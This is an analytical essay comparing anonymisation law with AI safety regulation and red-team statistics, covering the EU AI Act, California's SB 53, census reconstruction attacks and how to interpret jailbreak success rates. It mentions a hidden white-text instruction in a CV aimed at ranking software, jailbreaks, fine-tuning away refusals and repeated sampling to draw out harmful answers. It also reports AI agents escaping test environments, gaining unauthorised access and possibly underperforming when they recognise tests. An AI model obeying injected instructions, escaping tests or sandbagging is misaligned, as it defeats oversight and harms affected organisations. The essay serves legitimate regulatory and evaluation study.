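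The developer of software that ranks CVs must state in the instructions for use how accurate it is, but Article 15 does not require the developer to state how often hidden instructions work, such as a line of white text telling the software to rank the applicant first. It is also unclear whether a customer who jailbreaks a system they pay for is an "unauthorised third party".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from ordinary robustness, which concerns unintended changes. Article 15 has a paragraph for each. Software that handles misspelt CVs well may still follow instructions hidden in a CV, so a developer cannot use a test of one kind of robustness as evidence of the other.

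None of this applies yet, because the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus comes from the same package as the proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data, but it is already law. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

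The Commission attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting standards on robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission requested to support the law, is presumed to comply. These standards could therefore supply the levels and test methods that Article 15 lacks.

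Article 55 already applies. It requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This requirement concerns process, so a developer that ran good tests, found that every jailbreak worked and documented this would have met it. The developer would still have to act under a second requirement, to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the article does not specify how far it must reduce them.

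Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The law presumes a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs who drafted the Code of Practice assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Those who do not must show compliance in another way that the Commission finds adequate. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and states that keeping them is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

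A developer who signs may release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. The developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A tier might be "can guide a novice through every stage of growing a pathogen". The developer explains how it uses the tiers to judge risk, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers get around its safeguards.

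CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance. The final text of the Code requires measurable tiers, but these can measure capability instead of risk, and developers may estimate the risk itself with a word such as "moderate". This is looser than the "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the Code as requiring.

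Wasil and colleagues proposed a much stricter approach, in which regulators would set the thresholds. Their illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. They compare this with nuclear safety, where a reactor's design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. No current AI law contains such a limit, and one would be hard to enforce because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack.

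The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model to remove its refusals. The developer must test them as thoroughly as its safety argument requires. Safeguards matter little if the developer argues that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they need a demanding test if they are all that prevents a capable model from helping.

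All evaluations must meet three standards of rigour:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A developer might show this with large enough samples and a calculation of statistical power, which is the chance that the test would detect an effect of a given size.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

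The EDPB's draft on anonymisation has nothing comparable. The Code also requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The intruder test on the eye-drop trial included no such comparison.

The Code defines the attacker less clearly. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the "misuse actors" in the developer's risk scenarios, but the developer writes those scenarios. The Code is far more specific about people who might steal the model's weights. Developers must protect against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, have major attack infrastructure and start without access to the company. The Code does not describe jailbreakers in similar detail, although it could specify their budget, expertise and number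 of accounts.

The developer sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the testers counted as a harmful answer. Five samples are very few for checking a success rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

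The developer has to update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a much better test method. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It also has to reassess the risks before releasing a change that would undermine the justification.

The Code mostly prescribes a process. It also requires two results, acceptable risk and sufficiently robust safeguards, but the developer decides what "acceptable" means.

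### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

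The power to evaluate models matters most for attack tests, because it lets the Commission check a developer's result instead of only reading about it. The Commission has limited capacity for these checks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

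The first serious dispute is about models that escaped from tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

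Some lawyers say the Act does not reach such cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and that wording would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. The Code also covers development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If these lawyers are right, the AI Office can examine safety claims about the models a developer sells but has much less power over the more dangerous models the developer is still testing.

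### California, New York and the Paris Call

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish safety information. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The law does not require a model to withstand any particular attack.

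A developer can nevertheless break the law by departing from its own framework. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced "no successful jailbreaks" after leaving out the successful ones could therefore violate this ban. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

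Whether a developer has complied can depend on how its framework is worded. In an early complaint, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods.

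New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to achieve a safety outcome, and red-team evidence would have been central to any case about whether they had. The governor and legislature agreed to drop the ban and follow SB 53 more closely, so RAISE, like SB 53, will mainly require publication, along with incident reports within 72 hours.

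The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is a declaration, not a law. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported.

### What developers' own frameworks promise

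The EU's Code and SB 53 both rely on frameworks that developers write, so the value of these rules depends on what developers commit to in those frameworks. Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, a non-profit, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025.

They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each of the 12 companies a percentage score on every criterion, quoted the passage it was based on and explained their reasoning. They then weighted the criteria to calculate an overall score for each company. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

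The criteria that matter most for attack tests concern paired thresholds, one for danger and one for the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level of danger. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen until its safeguards have withstood 500 hours of expert attacks. An outsider can check whether the developer kept such a promise. The companies did poorly here, with a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, and even the combined best practices reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

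Some caution is needed with the percentages because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company that ran careful tests without promising to could still score badly. Scoring also took judgement, and the criteria follow a framework that one of the authors, Siméon Campos, had previously proposed with others.

Their observations about wording are more useful for a regulator. Most companies say that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to competitors' models. A law that punishes companies only for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, vague wording is legally safer because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of 500 hours of attacks.

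### A safety case in outline

A safety case has to show how its evidence supports its claim, which most frameworks do not do. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that safeguards prevent harm even if it has them (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

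Red teaming of safeguards belongs in a control argument. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous. It claims that offering the model as a chat service will not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon. With invented details, the safety case might have five steps:

1. Attackers can reach the model only through the chat service. The evidence is a security review of the servers that hold the weights.
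2. A novice would need correct help with at least eight of the ten stages of the work. The evidence is the judgement of biologists and a trial in which novices attempted harmless versions of the stages without the model.
3. A novice who attacks the safeguards for a month will get correct help with at most two stages. The evidence is a red-team test in which 40 paid testers tried for a month and none got past two.
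4. The testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the novices they stood in for. The evidence is their backgrounds, their hours and the prize they were competing for.
5. If someone publishes a better jailbreak, the developer will notice and block it within days. The evidence is a series of drills with jailbreaks that the monitoring team had not seen.

The red-team result directly supports only step 3, and even that step generalises from 40 testers to every novice. If someone steals the weights, step 1 fails and it no longer matters how well the chat service resisted attack. Step 2 is wrong if novices usually fail at the two stages that testers unlocked, and the same test result is then alarming.

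Laying out the steps also shows the developer which ones to redo when something changes. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, the developer has to repeat the test in step 3 and check step 5, but the biologists' work in step 2 is still valid. If the developer gives the model access to laboratory robots, the developer has to start again from step 2.

The Code does not use the term "safety case", but the justification in the Model Report, which lists the conditions under which it would fail, is close to one. In both, the developer chooses the steps of the argument, so a regulator can check the evidence for every step and still overlook a missing one, such as the possibility that a novice asks a biologist for help. The EDPB's "chain" of cooperating attackers would be a useful check for such gaps.

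### Anonymisation law and AI safety rules side by side

| | EU and UK anonymisation law | Article 55 and the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | Nobody can realistically identify a person in the data | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The developer follows its published framework |
| Assumed attacker | Anyone with means reasonably likely to be used; in the UK, at least a motivated intruder | Misuse actors in the developer's own scenarios; a defined group for theft of weights | Whoever the framework names |
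| Threshold | Insignificant likelihood, in the EU for every person | Set and justified by the developer | Set by the developer |
| Burden of proof | Mostly on the holder of the data, though the EU's top court has left this open | On the developer | On the attorney general, who has to prove a violation |
| Duty to retest | Periodic review recommended, with no fixed interval | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, and after major changes or incidents | Yearly review of the framework; new report for each new frontier model |

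Anonymisation law sets a firmer threshold than the Code. Its term "insignificant" is vague, but the organisation that wants to share the data does not define it. The Code is stronger on retesting, which makes sense because developers change their models far more often than a hospital changes a file it has released.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea of a fixed attacker from the UK's anonymisation guidance. If every developer had to test against the same novice and expert attackers, the AI Office could compare their results. Developers would still have to add attackers suited to their own models.

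### Where the comparison is weak

Identification is close to a yes-or-no event. In the HHS test, the hospital system could check whether each suspected match was correct. Some cases are less clear, such as when an intruder has narrowed a record down to two men, but there is a true answer, and someone with the original data can usually find it.

A model can give more or less help with causing harm, so its attack success rate depends on how much help counts as a success. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on a question about a pathogen. The model discusses the topic in 30 answers. Eight of those give accurate technical details, and one of the eight solves a problem that would have held up a trained biologist. The attack success rate is 30%, 8% or 1%, depending on which answers count. Testers have no record that shows the right cut-off, and they cannot check it by letting someone build the weapon.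 Two developers can therefore report very different rates for equally safe models, and a regulator who wants to compare them has to set the scoring rule first.

Misuse also depends on what the user could already do. Instructions for growing a bacterium may be new to a novice, familiar to a microbiologist and available in any university library. The difference the model makes, known as uplift, is what matters. One way to measure it is to give two groups of novices the same task, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. The Code lists such studies among its examples of evaluation methods. A red-team test without a comparison group can show that the model gave an answer, but not that the answer made anyone more able to cause harm.

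The EDPB's check of whether an inference still works without the person's record similarly uses a baseline. That baseline is easier to define because the record is either in the data or not, while the baseline for uplift shifts whenever another company releases a model.

New public data makes existing anonymous data riskier, whereas each new public model makes the next one look safer, because the next one adds less to what people can already do. The Code applies this reasoning to theft, exempting a developer from protecting its model's weights if a more capable model is freely available for download. This is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little. But if every developer judges its model against the others, the total risk can rise while each correctly reports that its own model added almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors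 could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

Finally, a model, unlike a dataset, can itself be the source of the danger. No outside attacker directed the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, and anonymisation law offers no guidance on such cases. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that testers of the census tables did not face. Wasil and colleagues cite early evidence that models sometimes do recognise tests, and the Code requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

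## What a successful attack shows

An attacker's correct guess about a person doesn't prove that the attack broke the data's protection. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, gave their race as white alone. Anyone who guesses that Jane Doe from the county is white will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if she had never filled in the form. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to separate what statistics reveal about a community from what they reveal about one of its members.

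An attacker can be right by chance, so an attack's success rate means little without an estimate of how often the attacker would have been right by guessing.

### The with-and-without comparison

The EDPB draft gives three ways to find out whether an inference depends on a person's own record. Ideally, the organisation traces how the attacker reached the conclusion. If the reasoning is too opaque to trace, it can produce the release twice, with and without the person's record, and see whether the inference works both times. If it has deleted the original data, it can try to show that the attacker could have drawn the same conclusion from general knowledge.

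A footnote puts the comparison in symbols. D is the original dataset, which includes data about a man called John Smith, and D′ is the same dataset without him. A is the anonymisation process, so A(D) is the actual release and A(D′) is what the release would have been without Smith. S is some fact about him, such as a diagnosis. If I stands for whatever else the attacker knows, the question is whether these two probabilities differ:

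P(S | A(D), I) and P(S | A(D′), I)

If an attacker could infer the same thing about Smith with his record removed from the data, the attacker has learned only about people like him. If removing it would change the inference enough that someone might act on the difference, the release has revealed something about Smith himself. For example, a table may show that 60% of men his age have high blood pressure. Removing him barely changes that figure, so an attacker who guesses that he has it is using general knowledge. But if he is the only man over 100 in the table, removing him leaves no data on men that age to infer from.

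The attacker must also be able to rely on the answer. In Example 20, one salary estimate is correct, but the EDPB disregards it because the attacker cannot tell which one it is.

### How the Census Bureau attacked its own tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many described single blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which had only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households between areas to protect people's privacy. It considered the swapped person-by-person file too risky to publish in full, but assumed the tables were safe because they contained only totals.

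In 2018 the Bureau simulated an attack that turned the tables back into records. Each published count gives an equation for the number of residents with certain characteristics, and a program searches for a list of residents that satisfies every equation. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the tables can be combined without a program. One table shows a single resident, who is white. Another shows that the white resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together they give a complete record that no single table contains.

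Only one list of residents, with ages in bands, fits the tables for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. The list includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is white and not Hispanic. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives on the block can learn his race and ethnicity from the list.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 308.7 million people. 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched the real census answers on all five fields, including exact age, and 91.9% matched with ages grouped into bands.

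The researchers then attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010, which contained names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. This gave them a race and ethnicity for 166 million people, and both were right for 68 million, or 41.2%. To simulate an attacker with perfect information, they repeated the attack using the census's own data on where people lived and their age and sex. This produced 268 million matches, of which 77.9% were right.

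The Bureau's earlier figures still circulate and are sometimes misreported. *Equitable differential privacy* reports that the Bureau re-identified 46.48% of the population, but that was the share of reconstructed records that matched a real person's characteristics, before anyone attached names. The Bureau's early figure for people re-identified with commercial data was about 17%. *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives 58% for re-identification with the census's own data, and quotes Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, calling the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". The Bureau decided that its old methods could not protect the 2020 census and switched to differential privacy.

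### How much was chance?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its attack with guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes were drawn at random from the national population. When they drew more random combinations of age and sex, these matched someone on a given block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

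Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the Bureau needed a baseline, but theirs overstates how well guessing works. It counts a random combination of characteristics as a match if anyone on the block fits it, so many guesses can match the same resident. Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only one record. Ruggles and Van Riper are also wrong to focus on exact age. They acknowledge that one of the tables can be rearranged into individual records that are nearly perfect, except that ages are in five-year groups. An attacker who already knows the target's age does not need to get it from the table.

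*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, each assigning different identities. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two reconstructions of a block could differ. They found that when ages are grouped into bands, 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one possible reconstruction.

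An attacker can do this calculation from the public tables alone, and so knows that the records in blocks with only one solution match the Bureau's file. This matters because Ruggles argues that an investigator, much like the attacker in Example 20, would give up after finding that most reconstructed records were wrong. However, the Bureau's file is the swapped one, so a household in it may really live somewhere else.

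In their 2023 paper, Abowd and colleagues also compared the attack with two ways of guessing race and ethnicity. One always picks the most common combination on the block, and the other picks at random, weighting each combination by its share of the block's population. The table shows how often each was right when the attacker used commercial data.

| Method | Everyone matched | Most exposed group |
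|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common combination | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Proportional guess | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The attack did worse than the simplest guess across everyone matched, so the critics were right about the headline figures. The most exposed people are those whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block, who are the only person of their sex and age band there, and whose block has only one solution. Without such a person's record, the tables would show nobody of that sex and age band on the block, and the attacker would have nothing to match. The with-and-without comparison therefore shows that the attack reveals these people's own answers.

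The gap between 95.4% and 3.3% still exaggerates the attack's advantage. The group contains only people for whom the most common combination is wrong, so guessing that combination was bound to fail, and 20.9% is the fairer baseline. The Bureau also used confidential answers to select the group. It left out anyone whom the commercial databases placed on the wrong block, but a real attacker would not know which addresses were wrong.

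Using the census's own data on address, age and sex, the attack matched 2.4 million people in this group and was right about 2.3 million of them, less than 1% of the US population. This result is strong evidence that a leak affected a small minority, but it does very little to show that most Americans were exposed.

Ruggles and Van Riper add that age, sex and race are not very sensitive, and that voter and property records often reveal them. Abowd and colleagues reply that other census tables could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. That is plausible, but their attack does not demonstrate it because they did not reconstruct households.

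In tests of possible remedies on the 2010 data, the method used for the 2020 census cut the attack's accuracy for the most exposed group to 21.7%, about the same as a proportional guess. Swapping half of all households between areas left accuracy at 76.4%.

### The Alabama lawsuit and the 2026 ban

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the new method. Abowd's written testimony in that case gave outsiders their first detailed account of the attack, and Ruggles and Van Riper then used that account. Alabama later dropped the suit, and states drew their voting districts from the protected data, according to Puresource News.

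On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all the Bureau's data products. The order took effect at once, without public comment (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). The Bureau must instead make data coarser, or withhold it if nothing else protects privacy (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026).

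The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that Bureau leaders read the ban as covering swapping as well as differential privacy. If they are right, the Bureau cannot use its 2010 method or its 2020 one. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials confirmed in August that they would have to stop publishing entire datasets. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) says the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local statistics.

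Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 standards, which the Bureau has said are no longer sufficient. The attack shows that the Bureau could not safely publish so many detailed tables about such small areas with the protection it used in 2010, but it does not show that noise is the only remedy. Coarser tables might also be safe, and the Bureau could run the same attack on them to find out how coarse they need to be.

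According to Puresource News, a three-judge court found that America First Legal, a conservative group, had sued too late over the 2020 method, and the group has refiled. A case about the 2020 census's statistical methods has also reached the Supreme Court, but the questions listed in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* are about whether the plaintiffs may sue, whether they sued in time, and imputation, which fills in people the census could not reach. A ruling therefore might not address noise.

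### Why membership inference is weak proof

Authors who suspect that a company trained an AI model on their work face a similar problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a positive membership inference result proves nothing unless we know the test's false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the text if the model had never seen it.

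Measuring it requires a comparison model trained the same way on the same data, but without that text. The comparison model corresponds to A(D′) in the EDPB's notation, with a trained model in place of a release. An outsider usually does not know the rest of the training data and could not afford to retrain a large model.

Testers often use other texts as a substitute. Suppose a novelist tests a book from 2021 against 1,000 novels published after the model's training ended, and the 2021 book is more predictable to the model than nearly all of them. The model may have memorised the book, or it may simply predict the language and events of 2021 better than later ones. The test could have a very low error rate on the newer novels and still flag every novel from 2021, including ones the model wasn't trained on.

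Zhang and colleagues suggest two better kinds of proof. An author can generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and hide it in the text before publication. If that string is later the most predictable of the 1,000 to a model, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000. The author can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

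Later work has provided the second kind of proof for some texts. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a Harry Potter book from a commercial model, which is much stronger evidence than a confidence score. But a patient whose record appeared once in the training data, without a hidden string, usually cannot use either method.

The developer is in a better position, at least with a small model. A hospital can train its disease model several times with a patient's record and several times without it, then check whether the results differ by more than the normal variation between training runs. Doing this for every person in a leading language model's training data is impractical.

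### When attack success rates can be compared

The success rate of a jailbreak depends on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated graders judge identical answers from two Meta models. For the same 520 answers from Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one grader, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human annotator.

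The low figure came from a grader that missed many fake news stories and fake reviews. The high one came from a grader that mostly flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The first grader made Llama-3 look safer than the older Llama-2 and the second made it look less safe, but only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human annotator found little difference between the models.

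Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

The human labels came from one person, so they are not definitive either. But large differences appeared whichever grader was used. With all eight graders, an attack that disables refusal inside the model had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than one that adds text to the prompt. A regulator can put some trust in a gap that large, but not in a three-point gap between two developers that used different graders.

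Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing attack success rates is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

Their main example fails the first condition. A research team reported that its new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for an older attack. The new attack collected 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and the team used another model to pick the most promising one. The older attack collected only one answer per request. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The comparison therefore does not show that the new attack is better.

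Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should therefore show that it beats asking the same question repeatedly.

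The right number of tries for a test depends on the attacker it represents. An attacker with an automated script can easily ask 392 times, unless the developer closes the account after three harmful requests. The attacker model should include the number of tries, and developers should report it next to the success rate.

The second condition fails if the requests are not really harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. It also fails if the grader makes different mistakes on different models. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the grader catches and FPR the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate will on average be

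TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader is more likely to flag the second model's answers.

The problem is worse when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will report a rate of about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the answers it flags will be harmless. Experts should therefore read the flagged answers before anyone treats them as evidence of danger.

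Even a real success may not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur points out that this depends on how often the attack would work on each. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, a success favours "unsafe" by 9 to 1. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptably safe ones, the ratio is only about 1.06 to 1. Testers can estimate the rate for safe models by running the same attack on models that the regulator already considers acceptable.

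These conditions matter less when the claim is that a model *cannot* produce something, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply them to red teaming that only looks for examples. Kaur calculates that if the procedure would wrongly report a reproduced success 5% of the time, such a report favours "can" over "cannot" by 20 to 1.

Whether such an example matters for safety depends on uplift, which is how much more the attacker can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires the same kind of comparison as the earlier one with and without John Smith's record.

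## What a failed attack shows

An attack that fails in all 3,000 attempts against a safeguard may still work occasionally. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and does not affect the others, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so any success rate above 0.1% would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. This makes 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For other numbers of failed attempts, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

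At a success rate of 0.1%, ten million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The true number could also be zero, and testers can't tell which from 3,000 failed attempts. To lower the upper bound to one success in ten million, they would need about 30 million attempts without a success.

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, or one in 174. Kaur thinks developers who see no harmful answers should also publish this bound.

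### Attempts that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between the model's answers within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would nearly double to 1.1%. Kaur reviewed nine documents in which AI developers report safety results, and none contained the information needed for this correction.

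Human testers make fewer independent attempts than the number of messages they send. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the last answer, has made one attempt. In the earlier invented safety case, 40 testers tried for a month and none got correct help with more than two stages. That counts as 40 attempts, so the upper bound on the success rate for comparable novices is 3/40, or 7.5%.

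The number of times testers repeat each prompt also matters, because a model's answers are partly random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

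An automated grader made these judgements. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would lead it to flag 63% of the requests. But it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers. Unless it made far more mistakes on Llama, most of the 74% were flagged correctly.

Even with independent attempts, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which is why the EDPB treats a passed test as evidence only about the attacks tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is only limited evidence against the test sets, because a test of safeguards should resemble what attackers send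 rather than what users ask in general. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### How much a clean result should count

The rule of three gives the highest rate that is plausible after a clean result. A regulator may instead want to know how strongly the result favours "acceptably safe" over "unsafe". Kaur's formula for this compares two hypothetical models. The unsafe one gives harmful answers to a share p_u of prompts, and the safe one to a smaller share p_s. The unsafe model gets through one prompt without a harmful answer with probability 1 − p_u, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For the safe model, the probability is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

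[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 0.1 means that a clean result is ten times as likely from the safe model. A regulator who started with even odds should then consider the model ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u. The table extends the two comparisons given earlier to rarer harms:

| Harm rates compared | How strongly 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate | Clean prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
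|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
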